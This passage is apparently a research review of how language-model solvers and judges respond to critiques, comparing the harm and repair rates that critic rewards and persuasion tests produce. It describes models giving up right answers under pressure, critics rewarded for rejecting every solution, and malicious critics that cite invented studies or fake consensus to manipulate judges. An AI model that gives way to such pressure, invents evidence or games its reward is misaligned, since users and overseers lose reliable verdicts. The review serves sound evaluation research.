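A reward for correct verdicts measures plain accuracy, so a critic that rejects every solution scores well when most of the training solutions are wrong. The reward also depends only on the verdict, so it doesn't discourage an overconfident tone in the rest of the critique.

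Better verdicts may also make little difference to the final answers. In one test, Xi and colleagues paired their critics with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a solver that writes long chains of reasoning, on university-level problems from TheoremQA. The supervised critic's verdicts were right only 24.4% of the time, about what a critic would score by approving everything, yet the solver's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 29.8% after revision. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, but accuracy rose to only 30.4%. Most of the gain probably came from the second attempt itself, but the experiment had no re-ask control to confirm this.

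Xi and colleagues also used GPT-4o to grade 600 critiques that had led to repairs. By its grading, 96.2% of the critiques were right about the original solution and 93.3% were of high quality. This is good evidence that few of the repairs were accidents, but the sample contained no solutions that were correct to begin with.

### Rewarding any change of answer

Some training schemes reward a critic for any change in the solver's answer. For the example critic that raises both rates by 10 points, this flip reward is +0.10 at every level of accuracy, because repairs and breaks count the same. The critic also gets the reward when the solver swaps one wrong answer for another.

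Early in their work, Han and colleagues tried a flip reward, which is the same for a correction as for a harmful reversal, and found that the two kinds of change cancelled out. Their "proposer" is an unusual critic that writes a hypothetical variation of a case, which the solver reads before answering the original question again. In two of their pilot cases, the task was to predict whether a hospital patient would die, and both patients survived. A variation that raised one patient's diastolic blood pressure from 52 to 70 lowered the solver's predicted risk of death from 64% to 15%, which corrected its answer. In the other case, a change in diastolic pressure from 49 to 60 raised the predicted risk from 3% to 59%, which made its right answer wrong.

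They then derive a rule for when to show the solver such a variation at all. If a repair is worth κ₊ and a break costs κ₋, the proposer should intervene only when

κ₊ × (chance of a repair) > κ₋ × (chance of a break)

With equal values, this is the incentive that the final-correctness reward creates. With values of 1 and 0.2, it is the repair-weighted one.

The final reward is positive when the solver fixes a wrong answer or keeps a right one, and negative when it breaks a right answer or leaves a wrong one uncorrected. The proposer can earn extra for plausible variations and for raising the solver's confidence in the true answer, but this extra can't be positive when the revised answer is wrong, so a convincing variation can't offset the penalty for breaking an answer.

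On the mortality task, training with this feedback seems to have shifted the solver toward predicting survival more than it improved its ability to tell which patients would die. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 84.2%, but the chance that the solver ranked a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived stayed at about 75%. Most patients in the data survived, so predicting survival more often raises accuracy even if that ability doesn't improve.

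The clearest drop in harm came from supervised examples. Han and colleagues trained proposers on cases where the solver should correct its answer and cases where it should keep it, then tested them on 138 diagnosis questions. The solver initially got 48 right. A proposer trained on 400 records led the solver to repair 36 answers and break 7. With 533 records, the solver again repaired 36 but broke none, so the harm rate fell from 15% to zero while the repair rate stayed at 40%. The comparison has only one run at each size, and the larger set also meant more training steps. But in three runs of the full method, the solver broke 0, 2 and 1 answers, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop from 7.

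An actor-conditioned reward would be stricter, because it credits a critique only if the critique identifies a real weakness, the solver acts on it, and the targeted part improves. A false objection to a correct solution would then get no reward, even if the solver accepts it, but it would get no penalty either unless the reward also subtracts for correct answers made wrong. Checking only the targeted part could also miss the kind of damage elsewhere that Yen and colleagues found.

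### Training the solver to withstand a challenge

The solver can also learn when to change its answer. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the model that receives the challenge and used no trained critic. The model answers a science question, reads a short message about its answer, and answers again. The message comes from a set of templates and contains no facts about the question. It opposes the answer, supports it, or neutrally asks the model to check its reasoning. Xu and colleagues choose among these at random during training, so the tone doesn't reveal whether the answer is right. If every message opposed the answer, the model could learn to change its answer whenever someone criticises it.

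The reward has four weights:

- +1.0 for repairing a wrong answer
- +0.6 for keeping a right one
- −1.0 for breaking a right one
- −0.1 for remaining wrong

A repair therefore earns 1.1 more reward than staying wrong, and a break earns 1.6 less than staying right. In the example with half the answers wrong and both rates up by 10 points, the model's reward would fall by 0.08 − 0.055 = 0.025 per question. On a yes/no question, switching raises the expected reward only if the model assigns its first answer less than about a 41% chance of being right.

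When Xu and colleagues raised the penalty for remaining wrong from 0 to 0.1, the share of questions repaired grew from 3.5% to 5.1%. At 0.4, repairs dropped sharply and the model changed more right answers to wrong ones. A larger penalty makes switching answers more attractive, but that alone doesn't explain why repairs fell.

The tests covered chemistry (ChemBench), biomedicine (TRQA) and earth science (EarthSE). Average accuracy after the challenge rose from 38.2% to 51.5% with Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.4% to 55.6% with Qwen3.5-9B. For the 9B model, Xu and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. The harm and repair rates here are converted from their averages over the three benchmarks.

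| Qwen3.5-9B | Harm rate | Repair rate | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.9% | 5.1% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 8.3% | 7.1% | 45.0% |
| Reward that separates the four outcomes | 7.3% | 13.9% | 50.1% |
| Adding the four weights | 4.7% | 13.5% | 51.2% |
| Adding emphasis on the second answer | 3.6% | 15.2% | 53.0% |
| Adding a finalisation model | 9.8% | 25.4% | 55.6% |

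Rewarding only the final answer led the model to correct more wrong answers but also to make more right answers wrong, with almost no net gain. Supervised training had a similar effect, and in its strongest version the model made more right answers wrong than it corrected. By contrast, the four-outcome reward, its weights and the emphasis on the second answer together tripled the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers, and lowered the rate at which it made right answers wrong to below that of the untrained model.

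The finalisation model then undid the reduction in harm. This separate model of the same size reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. Xu and colleagues present it as a way to make the final answer consistent, but it nearly tripled the harm rate and raised the repair rate by two thirds, so it was clearly also changing which answers were correct. The untrained model's score doesn't include this step, so the row before finalisation is better evidence of what the reward achieved.

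With the finalisation model included, ReCrit had a higher harm rate than the untrained model on all three benchmarks and at both model sizes. The largest increase was for the 4-billion-parameter model on TRQA. The percentages fit a test of 172 questions, on which the untrained model changed 2 of its 43 right answers to wrong ones, while ReCrit did so for 12 of its 42 and corrected 31 of its 130 wrong answers. ReCrit's harm rate of 29% was higher than its repair rate of 24%, but accuracy still rose by 11 points because three quarters of the first answers were wrong.

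Xu and colleagues write that Qwen3-Max, a much larger model, lost 6.98% of its initially right answers on TRQA. In their table, that figure is a share of all questions, as in the CTRL tables, so the harm rate was about 14%.

Because the challenges contain no facts, the repairs must come from the solver rechecking its own work. In one example, the model first predicted three peaks in the spectrum of a cubane compound. When asked only to verify its reasoning, it noticed that it had assumed too much symmetry and correctly changed its answer to five. Training the solver this way could make the same critic look less harmful or more helpful without any change in what the critic writes.

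Xu and colleagues don't report separate results for opposing, neutral and supportive messages, and the full interaction logs they publish all use the same neutral request to check the reasoning. The average harm rate could therefore be low even if the solver keeps correct answers when politely asked to check its work but changes them when told that it is wrong.

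## Choosing which side the critic argues: misleading critics and reversed challenges

A critic's harm rate in ordinary use is the product of how often it objects to right solutions and how often the solver then drops its answer. Suppose a critic objects to only 2% of right solutions, but the solver drops its answer in 70% of those cases. The harm rate is 0.02 × 0.70 = 1.4%, which looks safe. If the critic then moves to harder problems and objects to 40% of right solutions, the harm rate rises to 28%, even though the critic is no more persuasive. A critic that objected only to wrong solutions would show no harm, even if it could talk the solver out of nearly every right answer.

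In an assigned-direction test, the experimenter makes this choice for the critic, telling it to attack or defend a solution and giving the same instruction for right and wrong solutions. In the example, the harm rate when the critic is told to attack would be close to 70%. Because the critic's verdict no longer depends on whether the solution is right, any difference in how often the solver keeps right and wrong answers comes from the content of the arguments or from the solver.

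Such a test measures what a critic can do when told to, which may differ from what it does by itself. An objection a critic invents on request may also be more or less convincing than one it makes by honest mistake.

### Critics that always find fault

Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on question answering in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*. They call the critic a "judge" and describe three kinds. A constructive judge tries to help, a hypercritical judge treats every answer as flawed, and a malicious judge attacks only right answers, so it needs the answer key. The experiments cover the hypercritical and malicious judges.

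The critics also differ in the information they use. One uses none and sends a stock sentence expressing doubt. A second uses "parametric" knowledge, which is what the model learned in training, to write its own objection, and it may invent support for it. Ming and colleagues tried this critic in a scholarly style, which cites nonexistent studies and experts, and in a conversational style, which tries to make the solver doubt itself. A third critic searches the web and quotes real pages.

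In most of the experiments, the same model wrote the answers and the critiques. The solver was told to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted. The first two kinds of critic were tested on four question sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), WinoGrande (two-option questions about which word fits a sentence), GPQA Diamond (a hard subset of GPQA) and SimpleQA (short factual questions with open answers).

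One round of criticism lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 96.5% to 76.0% with stock doubt, 63.6% with conversational objections and 54.6% with scholarly ones. Applying the accuracy identity with the published repair rates gives harm rates of about 24%, 37% and 46%. Stock doubt, which contains no argument, therefore did about half as much harm as scholarly objections with invented evidence.

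OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, lost much less accuracy. On the same questions, o4-mini fell from 97.6% to 95.4% with the scholarly critic and to 91.3% with the conversational one. When a malicious critic raised stock doubts, o4-mini fell from about 98% to 93%. That was a larger loss than the malicious scholarly critic caused, so false evidence didn't always make an attack stronger.

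On GPQA, hypercritical conversational feedback raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 32.6% to 36.7%, but this net gain hides how many right answers it turned wrong. The malicious version of that critic left wrong answers alone and cut accuracy to 19.9%, which means it turned 39% of the right answers wrong. The hypercritical critic turned about as many wrong, but it also led the model to correct a quarter of its wrong answers, which were much more numerous.

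WinoGrande shows the effect of pressure most clearly because its questions have two options, so uninformed switching produces equal harm and repair rates. Below are the published repair rates for the hypercritical critic, along with harm rates calculated from them and the accuracy scores.

| Solver | Accuracy before | Scholarly critic: harm / repair | Conversational critic: harm / repair |
|---|---|---|---|
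| Gemma 3 12B | 74.8% | 38% / 58% | 45% / 61% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.4% | 52% / 48% | 60% / 60% |
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 64% / 66% | 54% / 78% |
| o3-mini | 88.5% | 10% / 30% | 28% / 82% |
| o4-mini | 91.3% | 7% / 44% | 22% / 68% |

Qwen's rates, and GPT-4o's with the scholarly critic, are almost exactly what a critic with no information would produce. The reasoning models changed their answers more selectively. With the conversational critic, o3-mini dropped 82% of its wrong answers and only 28% of its right ones. These models made few mistakes, so the rates for wrong answers come from small samples. Because each model criticised itself, the results don't show whether o3-mini was better at assessing objections or wrote more convincing ones when its answer was wrong.

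Ming and colleagues also replaced the Qwen critic with GPT-4.1, a stronger model, while keeping Qwen as the solver. On WinoGrande, this change raised the scholarly critic's harm rate from 52% to 74% and its repair rate from 48% to about 78%. The 78% figure assumes that the hypercritical and malicious versions turned equally many right answers wrong, as they nearly did with Qwen as critic. Because the two rates rose by similar amounts, GPT-4.1 was mostly more persuasive, rather than better at helping the solver tell right from wrong. In the conversational style, GPT-4.1 turned no more right answers wrong than Qwen did.

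### Real evidence and repeated objections

Ming and colleagues built a benchmark called WAFER-QA for the critic with web access. A search agent looked for evidence supporting an answer other than the one in the key, and they kept a question only if all three searches found some. The benchmark has 574 questions that come with a passage to read and 708 that don't. Most of the strongest solvers lost more than 50% in accuracy after one round, with o4-mini the exception.

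Some of these changes may have been reasonable. One question asks which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material, and the correct option in the answer key is plastic soda bottles. The critic argued for a different option, aluminium cans, with evidence that aluminium smelters use a by-product of oil refining. When Ming and colleagues told the solvers that they could acknowledge several valid answers, the solvers did so in only 14% to 27% of cases after hypercritical feedback. Repairs were rare on WAFER-QA, between 7.5% and 20.6%, as expected when the evidence supports an answer that the key marks wrong.

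Ming and colleagues then had a hypercritical critic object four times in a row. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen rose and fell in alternate rounds, and one of their most frequent answer patterns was right, wrong, right, wrong, right. The accuracy of o4-mini was much steadier, and its most frequent patterns did not alternate in this way.

In this design, the critic attacks whichever answer the solver currently holds, so on a two-option question a solver that always gives way switches answers every round. Its harm rate would be 100% after three rounds and zero after four. Researchers who use repeated objections therefore have to report the harm rate after every round or keep the critic arguing for the same answer throughout.

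### Tests with both directions in equal numbers

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), an earlier study, shows why a test of resistance alone can mislead. Its test is built from dialogues between two models about trivia questions. In half of the examples, the receiver has given a right answer and the other model argues for a wrong one. In the rest, the receiver is wrong and the other model argues for the right answer.

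A receiver that always switches or never switches scores 50% on this test. Untrained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.4% and 43.2%, so they would have done better by ignoring the other speaker.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models on examples of accepting good corrections, examples of resisting bad ones, or an equal mixture of the two. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B. The misinformation column comes from a separate test in which an adversary argues only for false answers.

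| Training | Misinformation adopted | Harm rate | Repair rate | Score on balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 45.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 58.3% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 49.3% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 22.7% | 19.6% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist scores best on the one-sided test, but on the balanced test the model almost stopped accepting corrections. Its harm rate of 49.3% is surprisingly high for a model trained to resist, but it includes training runs that produced a model that refused to answer at all, and refusals count as wrong answers here. The effect is clearer in Llama-3.1-8B, where resistance training cut the harm rate from 73% to 45% and the repair rate from 59% to 19%.

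Training only to accept raised the 70B model's harm rate by 13 points and its repair rate by 5. It had little effect on the 8B model, probably because the untrained model already accepted most of what the other speaker argued. Only balanced training substantially lowered the harm rate in all three models without greatly reducing repairs.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced 8B model decided when to switch answers. A simple statistical model predicted its choice correctly 96% of the time, and did nearly as well using only the probabilities the 8B model assigned to its own answer and the alternative. The balanced model seems to have learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible.

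That strategy requires naming an alternative answer. The receiver can recognise the right answer when a message supplies it, but has to find it when a critic only objects. The repair rates here therefore aren't comparable with those from stock expressions of doubt, even though both tests challenge right and wrong answers alike.

### When most changes are harmful but right verdicts survive better

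The receiver can also be a judge model, which picks the better of two responses. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of chatbot responses, 86 of which had a human preference. They then challenged each verdict by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or presenting reasons for one of the responses. A verdict counts as "right" here if it matches the human preference.

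The verdicts were stable when nobody challenged them. Asking the same question again changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none of them. In the main experiment, every challenge argued for the response the judge had rejected, and 49% of verdicts flipped.

Wrong verdicts flipped more often than right ones, 54% against 45%, yet 64% of the flips were harmful. There is no contradiction, because 68% of the verdicts were right to begin with. Out of 1,000 verdicts:

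| | Verdicts before | Share that flip | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 45% | 306 |
| Wrong | 320 | 54% | 173 |
| Total | 1,000 | 48% | 479 |

The harmful share is 306/479, or 64%. The harm rate is 306/680, or 45%. In general, with A the share of verdicts that start right, h the harm rate and r the repair rate,

harmful share of flips = A × h / (A × h + (1 − A) × r)

If half of the verdicts had started right, the same harm and repair rates would have given a harmful share of 45%. If 90% had started right, the share would have been 88%. The share therefore depends heavily on how many verdicts started right, even when the judge responds to challenges in the same way.

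With two possible verdicts, a judge that flips at random has h = r, so the formula reduces to A. Random flipping would therefore have made 68% of flips harmful, slightly more than the 64% that Dutta and Moharir found. The judges did a little better than chance at choosing which verdicts to change, but even this is uncertain because the nine-point gap between 54% and 45% comes from repeated challenges to the same 86 pairs.

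Whenever the harmful share exceeds 50%, more verdicts go from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so accuracy falls. In the example, it falls from 68.0% to 54.7%. But the share can't show whether the challenges did any worse than random flipping unless A is also known.

### Challenges that sometimes agree with the judge

If every challenge argues against the judge's first verdict, a judge that accepts whatever it hears will reverse its verdict, but so will one that becomes less sure whenever somebody objects. Reversals alone therefore can't distinguish the two. To separate them, Dutta and Moharir ran a second version with counterbalanced targets, in which they chose the response each challenge favoured without regard to the judge's verdict. About half of the challenges then supported the response the judge had already picked.

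When every challenge opposed the verdict, citing experts flipped 74% of verdicts and cut agreement with humans by 19.8 percentage points, from 67% to 48%. With counterbalanced targets, citing experts flipped 31.7% of verdicts and cut agreement by 3.3 points, while the other two kinds of challenge didn't reduce agreement.

Counterbalancing alone explains much of the difference. If a judge follows every challenge, those that support its verdict change nothing, so counterbalancing should roughly halve both the flips and the loss of agreement, to a flip rate of 37% and a loss of about 10 points. The measured flip rate is close to this prediction, but the measured loss is much smaller.

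The direction of the flips suggests that something else also changed. Across all three kinds of challenge, 19.4% of verdicts flipped in the counterbalanced version. The judges chose the favoured response 49.4% of the time after a challenge, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request, so about 9% of all verdicts must have moved towards the favoured response and about 11% away from it. The judges therefore flipped about 18% of the time when the challenge opposed their initial verdict and about 21% of the time when it agreed.

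Opposing challenges flipped 49% of verdicts in the main experiment but only about 18% here. The rates should have been similar, since supporting some verdicts doesn't change the effect of opposing others. The wording or some other part of the procedure probably differed. The judges may also have changed some verdicts just because they were challenged. A message saying that experts disagree could lead a judge to abandon its verdict even if the experts favour the response it chose.

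The 3.3-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of the damage a determined opponent could do, because half of the challenges supported the judge's first verdict. The 19.8-point loss doesn't show that an outsider could steer a judge to any verdict, because every challenge opposed the first one. To distinguish these two effects, an experimenter would need to report flips separately for opposing and supporting challenges, and for right and wrong first verdicts.

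Dutta and Moharir's robustness score has the same problem. It equals 1 minus the average of the flip rate and a measure of movement towards the favoured response. In the main experiment, both parts count the same flips, which gives a score of 0.51. With counterbalanced targets, the movement part is zero and the score is 0.90. The judges are the same, so most of that improvement comes from a different set of challenges.

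### Base rates in *Jagged Judges*

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, used newer models and a wider range of pressure. Nine judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified or scored text for safety, toxicity, machine authorship, and hedging or refusal on political topics. As in Dutta and Moharir's main experiment, the challenges argued against the judge's first verdict. They continued for up to ten turns.

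The six levels of pressure were mild doubt, a counterargument, an expert's opinion, an invented consensus of three reviewers, a mixture of all these, and a separate model that adapted its arguments to the conversation. Averaged over judges, the five scripted levels changed between 2% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the task. The adaptive persuader changed 62% to 91%, but it had an advantage because a verdict counted as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. Repeating the question or making trivial edits to the prompt changed only 2% to 9%.

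Five of the six datasets label the correct verdict. At the scripted levels, 56% to 63% of flips moved away from the label, and with the adaptive persuader 70% did. *Jagged Judges* concludes that the judges' tendency to give in outweighs accurate reassessment.

These figures are shares of flips, so they need the same correction as Dutta and Moharir's 64%. In the paper's own worked example, a judge gets three of five items right and the persuader flips all five verdicts, so 60% of the flips are harmful. That 60% is the judge's initial accuracy, since right verdicts were no more likely to flip than wrong ones.

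When a verdict has two options, the ratio of the harm rate to the repair rate equals the odds that a flip is harmful divided by the odds that the first verdict was right. Random flipping gives a ratio of 1.

| First verdicts that were right | Harm ÷ repair if 60% of flips are harmful | Harm ÷ repair if 70% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 65% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Judges that were initially right 75% of the time would have given up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones at every level of pressure, while judges that were initially right 55% of the time would have done the reverse. The flip rates roughly limit what the initial accuracy could have been. On the tasks with labels, the adaptive persuader changed an average of 75% of verdicts. If 70% of those changes were harmful, at least 53% of all verdicts must have started right and at least 22% must have started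 wrong. That would put initial accuracy between 53% and 77%, a range that covers every row of the table.

Base rates could therefore explain the 56% to 63%, but they can't by themselves explain the rise to 70%, because the judges began from the same verdicts at every level. Either the adaptive persuader was relatively better at overturning correct verdicts, or it flipped verdicts for tasks and judges with higher initial accuracy, where the scripted challenges had flipped few. The second explanation is plausible because a persuader that flipped every verdict would produce a harmful share equal to the initial accuracy, whatever it argued.

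*Jagged Judges* also lists three of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure level in which significantly more flips were helpful than harmful. This may be because most first verdicts in those combinations were wrong. One combination had a flip rate of only 3.4%, or about 31 flips if nine judges each assessed 100 items. That is too few for the reported significance unless the analysis counted the same verdict several times.

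The judges still become less accurate. If 75% of verdicts change and 70% of the changes are harmful, accuracy falls by 0.75 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 30 percentage points. That loss matters more than the ratio of harm to repair when deciding whether to let users argue with an automated moderator, while the ratio matters more when testing whether the persuader works better against the truth than for it.

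The choice of items can affect both how often verdicts flip and what share of those flips are harmful. Most of the datasets in *Jagged Judges* contain deliberately borderline cases. When the researchers repeated one safety task with ordinary items, the scripted challenges flipped 12% to 20% of verdicts instead of 18% to 29%, while the adaptive persuader still flipped about 70%. First verdicts are probably also right more often on ordinary items, which would raise the harmful share even if the harm and repair rates stayed the same.

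Difficulty can also make a judge look better at choosing which verdicts to give up. In *Jagged Judges*, the best predictor of whether an item's verdict would flip was how closely the nine judges had initially split on it. Dutta and Moharir found the same pattern with two judges. 43% of verdicts flipped when the judges initially agreed, compared with 75% when they disagreed.

When two judges disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is right. The 17 disputed pairs in Dutta and Moharir's data therefore had an initial accuracy of 50%, and the 83 agreed pairs must have had about 72% to give 68% overall. This assumes that the pairs with human labels split in the same proportions. If the judges flipped at random within each group, right verdicts would still flip 47% of the time and wrong ones 52%, because more of the wrong ones belong to disputed pairs. That would account for about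 half of the gap between 45% and 54%, even if no judge recognised a mistake.

Disputed items also offer a way round this problem. If two judges start with opposite verdicts on the same item, an experimenter can send each judge the case for the other side, which challenges one right verdict and one wrong verdict at the same level of difficulty. The experimenter can repeat this on other items where the judges' starting verdicts are reversed, so that a more compliant judge doesn't always start on the right side.

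## Stated confidence, authority and the receiver's own certainty

A critic told which side to argue can still vary in how sure it sounds, so "confidence manipulation" could mean two things. A critic may sound surer than its evidence allows, for example by calling a solution "definitely wrong" on a hunch. Or a critique may lower the receiver's certainty in a right answer, even if the receiver keeps that answer. Harm and repair rates can show how confident wording affects answers, but they miss any loss of certainty that doesn't change the answer. Detecting that loss requires measuring the receiver's probability of giving its answer before and after the critique.

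### Assertion, partial reasoning and full reasoning

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave multiple-choice questions to eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, found questions on which two models disagreed, and challenged one model with the other's answer. The challenged model's original answer was right in about half of the cases, and when it was wrong, they always chose a correct answer as the challenge. Each challenge in the table below names the alternative answer, so a model that accepted challenges whether or not they were correct would have equal harm and repair rates, regardless of how many options the question had.

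The formal challenges asked the model to assess the other model's reasoning, and included all of that reasoning, about half of it, or only the answer letter. Two casual challenges also gave only the answer letter. In a final condition, the model saw both answers side by side in a fresh session and picked the one it judged more accurate. The harm rate here counts only switches to the challenger's answer, and the last column comes from the accuracy identity.

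| Challenge | Harm rate | Repair rate | Correction rate | Raises accuracy if the share of right first answers is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, letter only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2% | 66% |
| Formal, half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6% | 60% |
| Formal, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1% | 59% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1% | 55% |
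| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6% | 64% |

The correction rate is the repair rate (how often wrong answers flip) minus the harm rate (how often right answers flip). Adding full reasoning to a challenge that gave only an answer letter raised the repair rate by 35 points and the harm rate by 29, so the correction rate rose by about 6. The reasoning helped the models choose a little better, but mostly it made them more likely to accept a challenge, whether or not it was correct.

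"The answer should be C" was the most persuasive wording and had the second-lowest correction rate. Compared with "Are you sure?", which also named an option without giving a reason, it fixed 28 percentage points more of the wrong answers but turned 33 points more of the right ones wrong. The formal letter had the lowest correction rate because the models rarely accepted it. The correction rate is zero whether a receiver accepts everything or nothing.

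The correction rate matches the change in accuracy only on a balanced set. If 65% of the first answers had been right, only the formal letter would still have raised accuracy, and "The answer should be C" would have lowered it the most.

Models accepted the formal letter 24% of the time and the assertive sentence 84.5% of the time, but tone may not explain the whole gap. The formal letter also said that reasoning would follow but included none, and it contained a reminder for the model to consider its own earlier analysis. The comparison between the two casual wordings is cleaner.

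When models judged both answers in a fresh session, the harm rate was 31% and the repair rate was 56%, compared with 45% and 66% when the full reasoning came in a follow-up message. Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o-mini, accepted the challenger's answer less often in the fresh session. The fresh session removed the user's disagreement, the order of the two answers in the conversation and the model's role as author together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. Removing only the speaker would be a narrower test.

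### Readiness to give way and the ability to choose

A receiver can have a higher harm rate because it gives way more readily or because it has become worse at telling good challenges from bad ones. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. From the harm rate h and the repair rate r, they calculated

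d′ = z(r) − z(h)

c = −½ × [z(r) + z(h)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). Sensitivity, d′, is zero when the receiver accepts true and false challenges equally often. Bias, c, is negative when the receiver gives way readily and positive when it is reluctant.

For example, when a user plainly disagreed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a harm rate of 4% and a repair rate of 46%. When the user kept repeating the same answer, these rates rose to 25% and 83%. The correction rate rose from 42% to 58%, but d′ stayed at about 1.6, so repetition made the model more likely to give way without changing how well it distinguished true challenges from false ones.

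The same formula gives an average d′ across Kim and Khashabi's models of about 0.9 for both casual wordings, 0.7 for the side-by-side comparison, 0.6 for full reasoning and 0.5 for the formal letter. These values are unstable for models that accepted nearly everything, but they suggest that the assertive wording, "The answer should be C", had a poor correction rate because models accepted it so often, not because it made them worse at telling right from wrong. The correction rate is a better guide to accuracy on a balanced set than d′, which better indicates whether the receiver is still discriminating.

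### Graded pressure and cited textbooks

Basta and colleagues tested seven models on questions that each model answered the same way every time. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. The messages stated no facts about the question. Four people who didn't know the study's design rated how much pressure each message applied. For instance, "I work in this field" scored 4.0 and "I'm one of the recognised authorities on this subject" scored 6.5.

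The table gives harm and repair rates for four of the models, in conversations where the user pressed for up to three turns.

| Model | Plain disagreement | Claimed expertise | Cited textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 7% / 61% | 14% / 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 82% / 92% | 97% / 93% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 75% / 90% | 78% / 86% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 62% / 88% | 74% / 86% |

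The re-ask control, a request to double-check, changed none of the right answers from GPT-6 Luna or DeepSeek, 11% of those from the 14B Ministral model and 21% from the 3B one. Reconsideration alone therefore can't explain most of the harm.

Compared with plain disagreement, citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling true challenges from false ones. DeepSeek accepted false challenges with a citation slightly more often than true ones, although the difference is within the margin of error.

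Basta and colleagues cited real books for right answers and invented books for wrong ones, in otherwise matched messages. Each citation named a book without reporting its contents. If the models had recognised the real books and relied on that, citations should have made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet four models became worse. Because the study never cited a real book for a wrong answer, it can't show whether doing so would do more harm than citing an invented one. Testing this would require citing both real and invented books for right and wrong answers alike.

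Stronger wording rarely made models more likely to concede. In single-message tests, statements rated as stronger reliably led to more concessions only in the 14B Ministral model. In the two GPT-6 models, each extra rating point roughly halved the odds of a concession. When users escalated over several turns, models were most likely to concede at the first challenge in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure, and whether the first answer was right.

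Basta and colleagues instructed three models to treat claims of expertise or repeated insistence only as reasons to re-check their answers. This mostly made the models change their answers less often. When critics claimed expertise, the instruction cut GPT-6 Luna's harm rate from 7% to 1%, but also cut its repair rate from 61% to 32%, with no reliable gain in d′.

### Peers who commit and peers with titles

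In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) replaced the single challenger with a group. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, read short statements from six invented peers, and answered again. The peers gave answers but no reasons.

When the peers were split, the harm rate was 15.6% and the repair rate was 32.7%. Six peers who agreed on a wrong answer raised the harm rate to 62.9%, and six who agreed on the right answer raised the repair rate to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude from these increases of 47 and 19 points that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

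The split group exaggerates this difference because it wasn't neutral. Three of its peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had the most support. That would already have kept harm low and raised repair in the split group. The gap is much smaller when the unanimous groups are compared directly (62.9% against 51.5%). Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that a bare answer may not help much with those.

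Another of their results suggests that agreement among peers mattered more than whether they were right. When all six peers backed the same wrong answer, 56.8% of the initially wrong answers changed to it, slightly more than the 51.5% that changed to the right answer when all six backed that.

A title had less effect than agreement. Labelling one peer with a title such as "research director" raised harm from 62.9% to 65.0% when all the peers were wrong, and repair from 51.5% to 54.0% when all were right. In the split group, the label raised harm by 5 points and lowered repair by about 2 points.

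Qu and colleagues report a much larger effect when they increased the number of titled peers from one to five. Changes towards the titled peers' answer rose by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. However, the untitled peers always backed the opposite answer, so the titled side also grew from one vote against five to five against one. Much of the rise could come from this change in votes. Only the evenly split case, with three titled peers against three untitled ones, isolates the effect of the titles.

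### Doubt without a changed answer

Qu and colleagues also varied how many of six peers committed to an answer, with the committed peers evenly divided between right and wrong. The rest said things like "I am not sure about this one." Models changed the fewest answers when no peer committed, 25.3% compared with 34.9% when all six did. But their reported confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell by far the most when no peer committed, by 2.93 points compared with 0.33 when all six did.

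Self-reported scores like these are a rough measure. Basta and colleagues also asked for confidence and found that most values fell between 83 and 99 even on wrong answers, too narrow a range to be useful. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, instead took probabilities directly from the model. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, which chose between two possible latitudes for a city. They read the model's scores for the two answer letters and rescaled them so that confidence roughly matched how often the model was right.

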